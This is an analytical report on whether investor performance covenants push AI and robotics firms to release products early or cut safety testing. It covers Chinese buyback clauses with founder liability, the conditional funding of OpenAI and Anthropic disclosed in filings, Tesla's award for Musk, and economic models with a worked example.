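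Evidence on what investors collect is weaker. Two widely circulated figures credited to Lifeng are that courts sided with investors in over 82% of buyback disputes and that only 4.62% ended in full repayment. In English, both appear in AI-generated summaries attached to Caixin's articles. The summaries describe the 4.62% in one passage as a share of all the disputes, and in another as a share of only those in which a court had to enforce its judgment. One summary also misstates Lifeng's count of 14,000 companies as "$14,000 companies". The reporters' own text in Caixin Global's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) supports the general picture, describing courts that enforce the agreements and owners who are increasingly unable to pay. The 82% is also close to Han Kun's 84.5%, but the 4.62% needs confirmation from Lifeng's own report.

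Han Kun's lawyers estimate that investors recover, on average, under 10% of the money in cases that reach enforcement. This estimate is based on the lawyers' experience, not on the 1,089 decisions, and it isn't comparable with Lifeng's figure, which is the share of cases in which investors recover all of the money. In one recent case, Hezong, a listed maker of electrical equipment and battery materials, had promised to buy back investors' shares in a subsidiary. Huang (2026), in *一审被判支付超3000万元回购款，ST合纵因子公司昔日对赌协议卷入纠纷*, reports that a court opened enforcement against Hezong for ¥278m and had recovered ¥10.6m, or just under 4%, by September 2026.

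But investors do much better when a buyback goes through. Han Kun's lawyers calculate that in most years since 2020, completed buybacks returned close to the original investment. Both results make sense if founders and companies that can pay usually pay or settle, and the cases that reach enforcement mainly involve those with little left to take.

### What a founder loses

Courts can freeze assets before issuing any judgment. Reuters describes two companies that failed to list as agreed. At Shandong Inlarin Technology, an investor sued the controlling shareholder and a local court froze his property. Zibo Tianheng New Nanomaterials announced that it could not reach its founder and that his bank accounts and main assets had been frozen.

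Zhong Lun, in the Chambers guide, lists further consequences: asset seizure, nationwide travel restrictions, a place on the national credit blacklist and, in effect, a bar on starting another company. People on the blacklist can't book hotels or use high-speed trains, according to TechCabal's *A founder's personal assets as collateral for failure* (2025), which draws on a *Financial Times* report. China also has no general personal bankruptcy law, so a founder who can't repay may owe the debt for life. Where such laws exist, founders can usually hand over what they own and have the remaining debt written off after some years.

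The debt can also reach the founder's family. Zheng (2023), in *Developments and Risk Prevention in Equity Investments in China*, advises investors to ask founders' spouses to accept liability. Some funds have tightened their terms since the wave of claims began. An executive at a state-backed fund told Olcott that founders must "put their house and car on the line" and that the fund had turned down a profitable, growing company because its founder refused. Another state-run fund checks founders' bank deposits and property before it invests.

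Some founders have enough bargaining power to limit their liability. Han Kun's lawyers report growing use of clauses that limit it to the founder's shares in the company, or to the value of those shares. The limit often doesn't apply if the founder acted with intent, gross negligence or fraud. A founder who knowingly released a dangerous robot might therefore owe the whole sum, although it isn't clear that a court would read the exception that way.

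A buyback lawsuit can harm a company even when it has cash. In *西科控股曹慧涛：让对赌回归本源 让创新长成雨林* (Wang, 2026), Cao describes a technology company that had ¥80m in cash but could not pay wages after a shareholder sued for a buyback and the company's accounts were frozen. Its staff fell from nearly 200 to a few dozen. A robot maker in that position would struggle to monitor and repair the robots it had already sold, whether or not it had released them too early.

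### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The draft interpretation of September 2025 would not change most founders' legal position. Liu and Gao (2025), in *回购更难、责任更重？*, explain that it confirms that VAMs with unlisted companies, their shareholders and their controllers are valid. Courts would refuse to enforce VAMs with listed companies or their controllers that are tied to measures such as the price-to-earnings ratio. Liu Junhai, a law professor, objects to treating listed and unlisted companies differently. Liu (2026), in *论投资风险对赌条款效力的二元论裁判思维*, proposes replacing controllers' unlimited liability with capped liability and eventually phasing VAMs out. The interpretation was still a draft in mid-2026, and scholars were still debating it.

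Meanwhile, attitudes towards the clauses were changing. In February, Caixin Global's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reported on calls for funds to use buyback clauses in a "reasonable" manner and described the clauses as far less reliable than many investors had assumed. In June, the State Council's general office promised rules on VAMs for private funds, which Cao calls the first such commitment in national policy. Neither development cancels promises founders have already made, and nearly 80% of deals in 2025 still had redemption rights, according to Han Kun data cited by Cao.

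### How much this could hurry a release

The threat to a founder can be strong even when investors recover little, because recovery measures only what the investor receives. Suppose the founder from the earlier example, who owes ¥146m on a four-year redemption right, owns ¥10m in total. If the investor seizes it all, recovery is about 7%, but the founder has lost everything and still owes ¥136m. A founder who expects this has a strong reason to do whatever would help the company meet the deadline.

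Renegotiation would weaken that reason more than low recovery does, because it can spare the founder entirely. Gu and colleagues describe a dispute over more than ¥200m in which the investor waited two and a half years after the trigger before asking for a buyback. The two sides resolved the founder's liability by agreeing that the company would buy the investor's shares and use them for a staff incentive plan. However, Gu and colleagues represented the founder, and law firms tend to publicise their successes. Nobody seems to have counted how many missed deadlines end in an extension or a waiver, and court records leave out founders whom investors never sued.

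State-backed funds probably have less freedom to be lenient. One fund executive told Olcott that few founders can pay but that the fund must show its government backers it has tried to recover their money. A director at a state-owned investment group told Reuters much the same, citing audits and inspections. Three executives gave Olcott estimates that state-run funds supplied about 80% of the capital in the market by 2024. A founder who owes a buyback to such a fund can't count on a waiver, even if the fund's managers are sympathetic.

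Founders' expectations when they made their decisions also matter. Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* reposted part of a *Financial Times* report in which a founder recalls that investors verbally promised never to enforce the clause, and says they never did in 2017 and 2018. A founder who believed this in 2019 would have felt little pressure from the deadline. If founder liability makes companies hurry, the effect should be stronger in decisions made since 2023.

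None of these court figures or press reports shows a founder releasing a product early to avoid a buyback. Founders have other ways to respond. Han Kun's lawyers warn that a few may falsify accounts or move assets out of reach. Cao says that some chief executives spend more than half of each day dealing with shareholders. Losing that time could harm safety work without leading to an earlier release.

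Listing deadlines made up 65% of the triggers in Han Kun's Beijing sample, close to the share Lin found for an earlier period. An early launch helps a company meet a listing deadline only indirectly, and probably helped very little when listings nearly stopped in 2024. The incentive to launch early may have returned since then. In the first half of 2025, 42 companies listed on Hong Kong's main board and raised HK$106.7bn, according to Yu and colleagues. Founders whose contracts accept a Hong Kong listing may again be able to meet their deadlines, though some investors insist on a particular exchange.

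Financial targets accounted for another 26% of the triggers, but Han Kun's lawyers do not separate revenue targets from profit targets. The remaining 9% concerned misconduct, such as a serious breach of contract or of the law. An unlawful release could set off a buyback under some of these misconduct clauses, which gives the founder a reason for caution. But investors seldom rely on these clauses in court, because they struggle to prove what happened inside the company.

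## What AI and robotics companies have disclosed about their terms

OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted conditional investments worth tens of billions of dollars. Most of the published conditions concern a corporate restructuring, a stock market listing or the supply of computing capacity, and releasing a product early would not make them easier to meet. The clearest exception is Google's financing for Anthropic, which depends partly on revenue. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those revenue targets, so they may have put little pressure on it so far.

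Outsiders know about these terms mainly because of American securities law. A company that plans to list files a registration statement, the Form S-1, with its main contracts attached as exhibits, and a listed company reports major new agreements on a Form 8-K. Both can redact parts of a contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that companies can redact information they treat as both confidential and not material, which roughly means not important to an investor's decision.

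Anthropic used this rule to withhold the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the units of capacity tied to Amazon's. That is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't expect to miss them, because investors would want to know about a target that put billions at risk. But lawyers can interpret "material" in many ways, and a reader of the contracts can't tell how close Anthropic is to any target.

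### SoftBank's 2025 instalment for OpenAI

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI agreed to raise $40bn, including $30bn from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*, reported that SoftBank would pay $7.5bn at first and $22.5bn by the end of the year. If OpenAI had not completed a corporate restructuring by then, SoftBank could cut its total to $20bn, although OpenAI could look for other investors to fill the gap. Ghaffary's source was a person familiar with the deal, so the contract may have contained other conditions.

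The restructuring concerned who owned and controlled OpenAI. A nonprofit governed the company, and the plan at the time was to make the for-profit arm independent of it. Releasing a model early would not have helped meet this condition. In SoftBank's earlier investment in the self-driving company Cruise, by contrast, the second payment depended on the cars being ready for commercial use.

The deadline could also have affected safety through the nonprofit's board, which could overrule the company's managers for the sake of its mission. OpenAI risked losing $10bn, which gave it a reason to settle the board's future powers quickly. Despite the deadline, it dropped its plan to become fully independent of the nonprofit in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October it completed a restructuring that left the nonprofit in formal control, and SoftBank paid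 the full instalment in December.

### Amazon's $35bn commitment to OpenAI

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50bn in OpenAI. The first $15bn was due at the end of March, and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes the filing in which Amazon recorded that investment. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon may buy the remaining $35bn of shares at any time, but it must buy all of them once OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. The obligation ends if Amazon hasn't invested the money by December 31, 2028, or by an earlier date in some circumstances.

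GeekWire found that the definition of the milestone was blacked out in the contract Amazon disclosed. Amazon has five business days to pay once OpenAI meets the milestone. If OpenAI goes public, Amazon has until the later of four weeks after OpenAI's notice or five business days after the public S-1. Amazon also withheld the events that would end its obligation, the definition of a material breach and the conditions for buying the shares.

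Journalists speculated that the secret milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match or exceed human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. GeekWire took a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a sign that it wasn't: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, as parts of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once could, so his remark doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI. If AGI were the milestone, OpenAI would have a $35bn incentive to declare that a model qualified, but might not have to release the model. Amazon said it expected to invest the $35bn "in the coming months", so the parties probably had in mind a milestone they could reach sooner, perhaps the listing itself.

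The condition puts the most pressure on OpenAI when the company is doing badly, because Amazon pays a fixed price for its shares. Investors agreed that price in February 2026, when they valued the company at $730bn before the new money. If the shares double, Amazon will want to buy whether or not OpenAI has met the milestone, since $35bn will buy stock worth $70bn. But Amazon will probably wait until the contract forces it to buy if the shares halve and its $35bn would buy only $17.5bn of stock. OpenAI would then have to meet the milestone or go public to get the money, at a time when other investors were also offering less.

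A listing would help OpenAI even in a poor market. According to the 8-K, if Amazon's conditions are met only after the listing, Amazon buys ordinary shares at the same effective price as before. OpenAI could therefore list at half its 2026 valuation and, subject to those conditions, still receive $35bn at that price. This gives OpenAI a reason to list sooner, which only indirectly adds pressure to release products sooner.

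The private part of the deal may matter more for product releases. GeekWire reports that Amazon's $35bn commitment ends if a separate collaboration agreement between Amazon and OpenAI ends. The companies are together building software that lets AI agents remember earlier work and act across several computer systems, and in February they expected to launch it within a few months. The collaboration agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a late launch would allow Amazon to cancel it. If it would, OpenAI could lose the $35bn by delaying the software. That arrangement would be close to the launch-date term that Lin sketched for Chinese startups. There is no evidence that the agreement works this way, but the published documents don't rule it out.

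### Google's revenue-linked financing for Anthropic

Accounts differ on how much of Google's deal with Anthropic is conditional. Fortune (2026) described the terms announced in April as $10bn immediately and $30bn dependent on milestones. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, summarises the October S-1. The article puts the first payment at about $10bn and the further financing, which Anthropic can request through December 2030, at up to $20bn.

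The missing $10bn probably went into the funding round that Anthropic closed in May. Anthropic (2026) announced that this round included $15bn that large cloud companies had already committed, including $5bn from Amazon. If the other $10bn came from Google, the April commitment of $30bn would have fallen to $20bn, and both accounts would be right. Rijo's article on the exhibits supports this reading because it puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30bn.

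The S-1 also gives more detail about the "milestones". Zinner lists two kinds of condition: those arising under certain compute agreements with third parties, and targets for Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. Google can defer the funding that depends on revenue, so a missed target may delay the money without cancelling it. Anthropic had drawn none of the $20bn by the end of June.

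A target based on the past twelve months rewards early release. If a product would earn $500m a month, releasing it two months late takes $1bn off the next twelve-month total. That would be decisive for most companies, but Anthropic earned $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), and $1bn is about 3% of that. A two-month delay would determine whether Anthropic met its target only if the company were already very close to it.

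Anthropic's growth has probably kept it well above its targets. It earned $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 and an estimated $17bn in the third quarter alone. At that rate, its twelve-month total grows by billions each month even if the company releases nothing new. The targets could get harder to meet if they rise each year until 2030 while growth slows. Because Anthropic withheld the figures, nobody outside the deal can say when that might happen.

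### Funding that depends on computing capacity

The April and October accounts of Amazon's funding for Anthropic also give different amounts, but the figures reconcile exactly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing CNBC, reports $5bn upfront and up to $20bn more tied to "commercial milestones". Zinner describes up to $15bn more, available in steps of $5bn as Anthropic meets compute-capacity milestones under the companies' commercial agreements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon reported investing $5bn under the April deal and another $5bn in the May round, which left $15bn of a $20bn facility. "Commercial milestones" was probably a loose description of capacity milestones in a commercial contract.

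These milestones presumably measure how much computing power Amazon has supplied or how much Anthropic has agreed to take. Anthropic can't meet them alone, since Amazon has to provide the capacity. Releasing a model early might help slightly by bringing in customers who use more capacity. But Anthropic could use the same capacity to train or test models, so another month of safety tests would not obviously delay the next $5bn.

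The chipmaker AMD agreed to a similar arrangement, under which it would buy up to $5bn of Anthropic's shares as delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. "Deployment" here presumably means putting the chips into use in data centres, which can happen months before anyone releases a model that runs on them.

Broadcom's deal to lease equipment to Anthropic includes a term that looks more like a penalty. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42bn in notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period", a difference of $40m a year on $1bn of notes. But breaking a lease or loan agreement is different from missing a sales or launch target, so the term at most distantly resembles the performance covenants in Chinese startup deals.

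### What happened to the undrawn money when Anthropic listed

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and turned part of its conditional funding into cash. Google had an option to buy up to $10bn of shares at the listing price, and any purchase would reduce the financing still available by the same amount. Google had not exercised the option when Anthropic amended its filing on November 2. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) named Google among seven companies that had bought $26.0bn of shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

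*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Google's purchase at about $10bn, which leaves another $10bn subject to conditions. AMD paid $2.5bn at the same time, which counts towards its $5bn commitment. The first $2.5bn of milestones will therefore bring in no further money, and up to $2.5bn remains after that. Amazon took no part in the private sale, so its $15bn is presumably still available on the old terms. In total, up to $27.5bn would still depend on conditions, down from $40bn before the listing.

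A cap on Amazon's ownership could affect whether its remaining investment in Anthropic comes as shares or loans. The October S-1 described a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which Amazon could waive. Interest-free loans would cover any amount it couldn't hold as shares. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding stock. It may have waived the cap, or the two percentages may be based on different share counts. If the cap still applies, Anthropic might have to take the next $5bn as a loan, which would make the money less attractive.

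Google's revenue targets now matter much less to Anthropic than they did in the spring. The company expects to keep about $117bn from the share sales after fees, so the remaining $10bn from Google is less than a tenth of what it raised in one week. Such targets would matter much more to a startup waiting on half of its cash.

Google and Amazon also cannot use votes to speed up a release, because both hold shares that carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people without a financial stake, that elects a majority of the board. It also states a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Any pressure from suppliers would have to come through their contracts, and Zinner cautions that the existence of contractual rights doesn't show that anyone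 has used them this way.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, about a month after signing its agreement with Google, Anthropic restricted access to its new model Mythos instead of releasing it generally. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A general release would probably have earned more, and the extra revenue would have counted towards Google's targets. The decision is therefore evidence against the claim that revenue-linked funding forces companies to release their products.

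The case shows that a company can hold back a product while a revenue covenant is in force, but it is weak evidence of what a company would do if it were in danger of missing its targets. If Anthropic was comfortably above its targets, as its statement in the S-1 suggests, restricting Mythos put none of Google's money at risk. Anthropic also had other products to sell, and the selected organisations could become paying customers. Investors were still willing to fund the company, which raised $65bn the following month.

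A similar decision by a company just short of its target would be much stronger evidence, as would internal records showing whether anyone at Anthropic mentioned Google's targets when discussing the release. Neither is available, and Anthropic's decision is also consistent with the targets having no influence.

### Bills that Anthropic must pay anyway

Anthropic's bills for computing capacity probably give it a stronger reason to sell than any of these conditions do. It has promised to spend at least $44.9bn with Microsoft, about $114.5bn with Google and $110bn with Amazon over periods ending between 2033 and 2036, however little capacity it uses. About $70.7bn of its total commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68bn.

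Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills remain, so a fall in sales would hurt quickly. The company has some protection because $213.8bn of its $895.4bn in purchase and lease commitments can be cancelled or depends on conditions that haven't been met, EconoTimes reports. Growth has also reduced compute and infrastructure costs relative to revenue, from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of it a year later.

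A minimum bill isn't a performance covenant, since nothing in the contract changes when sales disappoint. But it makes the effect of covenants harder to detect. If Anthropic rushed out a model in 2027, the need to cover $70.7bn in bills would explain the decision at least as well as Google's revenue target. Google is both an investor that rewards revenue and a supplier that must be paid from it.

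### Chinese companies and the listing deadline

Chinese AI and robotics companies usually grant investors redemption rights that end when the company lists. Pony.ai and WeRide, two self-driving companies that listed in New York in late 2024, had raised money by selling preferred shares with these rights. MiniMax, an AI model developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had done the same. In each case the preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing, and the redemption rights ended.

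All three used holding companies in the Cayman Islands. The AI model developer Zhipu and the humanoid robot makers UBTech and Unitree are mainland companies, so their founders are more likely to have been personally liable for a buyback. Only the contracts for each funding round could confirm this.

Stock exchange rules shape these rights as much as investors do. The Hong Kong exchange requires early investors' special rights to end at listing. It also expects these investors to give up redemption rights before the company first applies to list, unless they can use those rights only if the listing fails. Mainland regulators expect companies to terminate most valuation adjustment mechanisms (VAMs) before applying, though they allow some that do not bind the company itself.

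The rules give a founder close to a deadline a reason to file early, because investors who have suspended their redemption rights for the application can't demand a buyback while it is pending. A founder with three months left may gain more from completing the application than from shipping a robot. If the application fails, the rights can revive, and the founder could again face a buyback, with less time and probably less cash.

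The company still has to qualify to list, and early sales can help. Hong Kong has a listing route for specialist technology companies, including AI and robotics companies. Those with at least HK$250m in annual revenue from their technology can list at a lower valuation than those with less. A robot maker with HK$230m in sales near the end of its financial year would have a reason to deliver another HK$20m of robots before the year closed. Together, the redemption deadline and the listing rule could reward shipping robots early, even though the redemption right doesn't mention them.

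Listing documents can show what terms a company signed, but they cover only companies that went public, whose founders avoided the buyback. Companies that missed the deadline and never listed appear mainly in court records, which seldom explain how they made product decisions.

### Tesla's pay award for Elon Musk

The pay award that Tesla shareholders approved for chief executive Elon Musk in November 2025 ties a reward to deployment more directly than any of the investments above. It works much like a performance covenant but falls outside the definition used here because it sets an executive's pay, not an investor's terms. The award has twelve parts, each worth roughly 1% of Tesla's shares. Musk has ten years to earn them, and each part requires both an operational milestone and a set stock market value, starting at $2tn and ending at $8.5tn.

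Two of the operational milestones are delivering a million robots and having a million robotaxis in commercial operation, and neither depends on how many people the machines injure. The rest concern vehicle deliveries, subscriptions to Tesla's driving software and profit. An early launch helps with the robot milestone because every robot delivered counts towards the total. It helps with the robotaxi milestone only if the robotaxis stay in service, so a regulator that ordered them off the road would undo the gain.

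The large targets and ten-year period weaken the incentive to skip any particular test. A three-month delay uses up 2.5% of the period. A delay that long could matter a great deal near the end if Tesla had delivered 950,000 robots, but in the early years it makes little difference to whether Musk reaches the delivery target. The market value condition also gives him a reason to avoid an accident serious enough to lower the share price.

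Unlike the AI investments, the award goes to an executive rather than the company. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, the company may wait longer for money, and its chief executive loses only indirectly. If Tesla misses the award's targets, Musk personally forgoes shares that could be worth tens of billions of dollars, and he has great influence over when Tesla releases its robots. This personal stake makes the award similar to a Chinese VAM with founder liability, except that Musk would forgo a gain rather than owe money.

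### Early release and exemptions for safety

The table lists each arrangement's trigger and the money that still depended on it after Anthropic's listing, or at signing for the others.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Amount | Deadline | Would early release help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI | Corporate restructuring | $10bn of a $30bn investment | End of 2025 | No |
| Amazon and OpenAI | American listing or a secret milestone | $35bn | End of 2028 | Indirectly for the listing; unknown for the milestone |
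| Google and Anthropic | Revenue over twelve months; conditions under compute agreements | $10bn | December 2030 | Yes, for the revenue targets |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Computing capacity | $15bn, in steps of $5bn | Not reported | Very little |
| AMD and Anthropic | Delivery and deployment of chips | $2.5bn | Not reported | Very little |
| Chinese redemption rights | Listing | Usually the investment plus a fixed return | Varies | Indirectly |
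| Tesla and Elon Musk | Robots or robotaxis, together with market value | About 1% of shares for each part | Ten years | Yes |

Only Google's revenue targets and Tesla's award clearly reward early release, and only Google's targets belong to an investment. Amazon's secret milestone could also reward early release, and the $35bn that depends on it is more than all of Anthropic's remaining conditional funding. These companies are some of the best funded in the industry. A robotics startup with four months of cash may have accepted a launch milestone that never appears in a public filing, so the absence of such terms here is weak evidence about smaller companies.

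None of the terms described here gives a company extra time for safety testing. The closest is Google's right to defer payment, but that right protects Google. The passages that the companies blacked out could still contain an exemption. A contract could easily pause a deadline while an outside evaluator examined a model, up to a limit of perhaps 90 days. A revenue target would need a different clause, because sales lost during the pause would continue to lower the twelve-month total after it ended. The parties could lower the target by an agreed amount for each month of testing, but the investor would have to trust that the company had delayed for safety and not because the product wasn't selling.

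## What economic theory predicts and experiments show

Economic theory suggests that a performance covenant can lead a company to cut safety work. The risk is greatest when the company is close to its target, outsiders would not notice the cut, and the company would pay for some but not most of the damage from an accident. Experiments support parts of this argument, but most of them involved students and small sums. Economists developed most of the relevant models to explain pay, misreporting or innovation, so applying them to safety work requires further assumptions.

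### Rewarding the task that is easier to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may spend less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the model, giving more attention to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so a reward for one draws attention away from the rest.

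In the simplest case, an employer can measure launch work perfectly and can't measure testing at all. The best reward for an extra hour of launch work is then

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of an extra hour of launch work, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour of testing. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is the number of testing hours the worker drops for each extra hour of launch work. If a launch hour is worth $100, a testing hour is worth $150 and each launch hour displaces half an hour of testing, the best reward is $100 − $75 = $25. If a testing hour is worth more than $200, the employer should offer no reward for launching.

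The effect reverses if one task makes the other easier. Fixing a bug that makes a robot fall over brings the launch closer and also prevents injuries, so a launch bonus would encourage that kind of safety work. The concern is work that only delays the launch, such as another month of looking for rare failures.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the idea to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can't easily measure attention to detail. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often include rewards for timely completion. In the renovation model, where the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays a fixed sum. This result assumes that builders do some careful work without a bonus, because people enjoy work up to a point. That assumption seems reasonable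 for most safety engineers, but perhaps less so for a founder about to run out of cash.

The homeowner lives with the bad plumbing and so has a reason to avoid a contract that encourages it. If a robot injures someone, the investor may lose part of a stake, but the injured person bears much of the harm. Investors therefore have less reason to weaken a launch incentive than the employer in the economic model does.

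The founder's own shares help somewhat. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that strong incentives do less damage when workers own the asset they might neglect, and a founder who owns 40% of a company will care about its reputation. But ownership protects outsiders only from harm that would eventually lower the share price.

### Interim results and false reports

Investors who pay in tranches keep the option of abandoning the project. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, argue that this tempts founders into "window dressing", making short-term results look better than they are. A robotics founder might, for example, move engineers from testing to work on a demonstration.

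Cornelli and Yosha's remedy is a convertible security, which the investor can exchange for shares. Good interim results make the investor less likely to abandon the project but more likely to convert and take a large part of the profits, so a founder who exaggerates them risks ending up with a smaller share. In the published paper, Cornelli and Yosha conclude that a well-designed convertible prevents window dressing. In an earlier draft, *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt* (1997), they claimed only that it reduces the practice.

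If this is right, American startups have some protection against exaggerated results because their investors usually hold convertible shares. Chinese valuation adjustment mechanisms (VAMs) lack this protection because better reported results reduce what the founder owes, so the founder gains from exaggerating them without any offsetting loss. But even convertible shares may not restrain a founder whose company will close without the next payment, since the founder would rather have a smaller share of the profits than none.

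Wang and Wang (2007), in *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing*, find that staged funding with convertibles can come close to the best possible outcome for the founder and investor together, a measure that leaves out anyone a product might injure. In their model, the investor also acts on performance thresholds that the contract need not state, so a founder may feel pressure from unwritten milestones.

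*Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a two-stage project whose founder can secretly divert money instead of working. Only the founder knows when the first stage is complete, but everyone can see when the whole project is finished. If the contract sets a single final deadline, a founder still on the first stage as the deadline approaches will stop trying. The investor would like to end the project then, but threatening to do so would lead the founder to falsely claim progress.

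The best contract in this model guarantees funding up to a soft deadline. A founder who reports progress then gets a short, fixed period to finish. A founder who reports none by the deadline goes on probation, during which the investor may end the project at random until the founder reports progress. The contract deters false reports because a founder who lied would have to complete both stages in the short period meant for one. Green and Taylor conclude that investors should tolerate some delay on complex projects whose progress they can't check. They also cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

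This contract is a problem for safety because it relies on everyone being able to recognise a finished product. People can see that a robot has shipped, but not whether the company tested it properly. Final testing usually comes late in a project, when the contract sets its short, hard deadline. A contract that is good at preventing false reports could therefore increase the pressure to skip tests. Green and Taylor mention a model by Biais and colleagues (2010) that is closer to the problem of accidents. In that model, a manager must make a hidden effort to prevent large losses, which the investor can see only after they occur.

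### Tolerating failure and setting the target

A covenant could also discourage a company from trying a safer but unproven design. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker who chooses between a familiar method and a new one over two periods. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of working to 70%. The new method is worth trying first if its initial chance is at least

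0.5 / (1 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 41.7%

A new collision-avoidance system with a 43% chance of working is worth trying, even though it is more likely to fail at first, because a success would improve the second period too. If an investor ended the project after any failure in the first period, the threshold for trying the new system would rise to 44.1%, and the old system would be the better choice.

Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. Someone who fails first and then succeeds may earn more than someone who succeeds first and then fails. The threat of ending the project has mixed effects, because it can discourage exploration but also stops people from doing nothing. Exploration does not necessarily improve safety, since an untested method might make a product safer or more dangerous.

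Xue and Yun (2022), in *The optimal performance target of valuation adjustment mechanism agreement*, treat the VAM as an option that pays the investor if the company misses its target. A higher target makes a miss more likely and the option more valuable, which may explain why investors push for excessive targets. The best target, given what the founder will accept, is higher for longer agreements and lower for riskier projects. By that standard, a robotics startup with an unproven product and a one-year VAM should have a low target.

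Xue and Yun also find that a VAM leads founders to make their best effort, and count this as a benefit. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, however, effort directed at a revenue target may come at the expense of testing.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A robotics company will receive a $100m tranche if its robot ships by a deadline. Cutting the collision tests would raise its chance of making the deadline from 40% to 60% and save $5m. It would also raise the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cause $2bn of damage, of which the company would bear $500m.

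expected gain to the company = 20% × $100m + $5m = $25m

expected loss to the company = 2% × $500m = $10m

The company comes out $15m ahead, so it cuts the tests. Society as a whole, including the company, can expect 2% × $2bn = $40m of extra damage. The tranche doesn't offset this, because it only moves money from the investor to the company. The $5m saved on testing offsets only a small part of it.

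Without the tranche, cutting the tests would save the company $5m but add $10m in expected losses, so it would keep them. The covenant therefore causes the cut in this example. It does so only if the company would lose between $250m and $1.25bn in an accident, or 12.5% to 62.5% of the damage. If it would lose more, it keeps the tests despite the tranche. If it would lose less, it cuts them even without a covenant, because the $5m saving exceeds the expected loss. A startup worth $200m is below the range because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Many young robotics companies may be too small for covenants to affect this decision much.

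The example also assumes the tranche is worth its full $100m to the company. But the company gives up shares in return, and it might be able to raise the money elsewhere. If missing the tranche only meant selling shares to someone else on terms that cost $20m more, the gain from cutting the tests would be 20% × $20m + $5m = $9m, and the company would keep them. It would cut them only if losing the tranche cost more than $25m. This is one reason to expect more pressure on a company with four months of cash than on OpenAI or Anthropic.

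The effect of distance from the target depends on how uncertain the finishing date is. The table assumes that this date follows a bell curve, with about a two-thirds chance of falling within 30 days of the company's forecast, and that cutting the tests saves 15 days.

| Forecast finish, with full testing | Chance of making the deadline with tests | Chance without tests | Gain from cutting | Decision, given a $10m expected loss |
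|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days late | 2.3% | 6.7% | $9.4m | Keep the tests |
| 30 days late | 15.9% | 30.9% | $20.0m | Cut |
| About a week late | 40.1% | 59.9% | $24.7m | Cut |
| 30 days early | 84.1% | 93.3% | $14.2m | Cut |
| 60 days early | 97.7% | 99.4% | $6.7m | Keep the tests |

The company cuts the tests if it expects to finish anywhere from about 58 days late to 43 days early. Even a company a month ahead of schedule cuts them, because a 9-percentage-point increase in its chance of receiving $100m and the $5m saving are together worth more than the added risk.

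Founder liability can reverse the decision of a company outside this range. Suppose the founder of the company that is 60 days late owns 40% of it. The founder's share of the gain from cutting the tests is $3.8m and of the expected loss $4m, so the founder keeps them. If the founder would also owe an investor $50m for missing the deadline, the 4.4-point increase in the chance of meeting it is worth another $2.2m, and the founder cuts the tests. A founder with only $3m to lose would still keep them, unless other consequences, such as being put on a debtor blacklist, mattered as much as the money.

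Making the founder personally liable for accidents would discourage cutting, but few founders could pay a large enough penalty. In the original example, the founder gains $10m from cutting and expects to lose $4m, for a net gain of $6m. Because cutting raises the accident risk by only 2 percentage points, the personal penalty would have to exceed $300m to outweigh that gain.

This analysis assumes that the founder knows the accident risk, which a company learns by testing. A founder who thought cutting the tests would raise that risk by more than 5 percentage points would keep them, but one who believed the robot was already safe would see no harm in cutting them, even if that belief was wrong.

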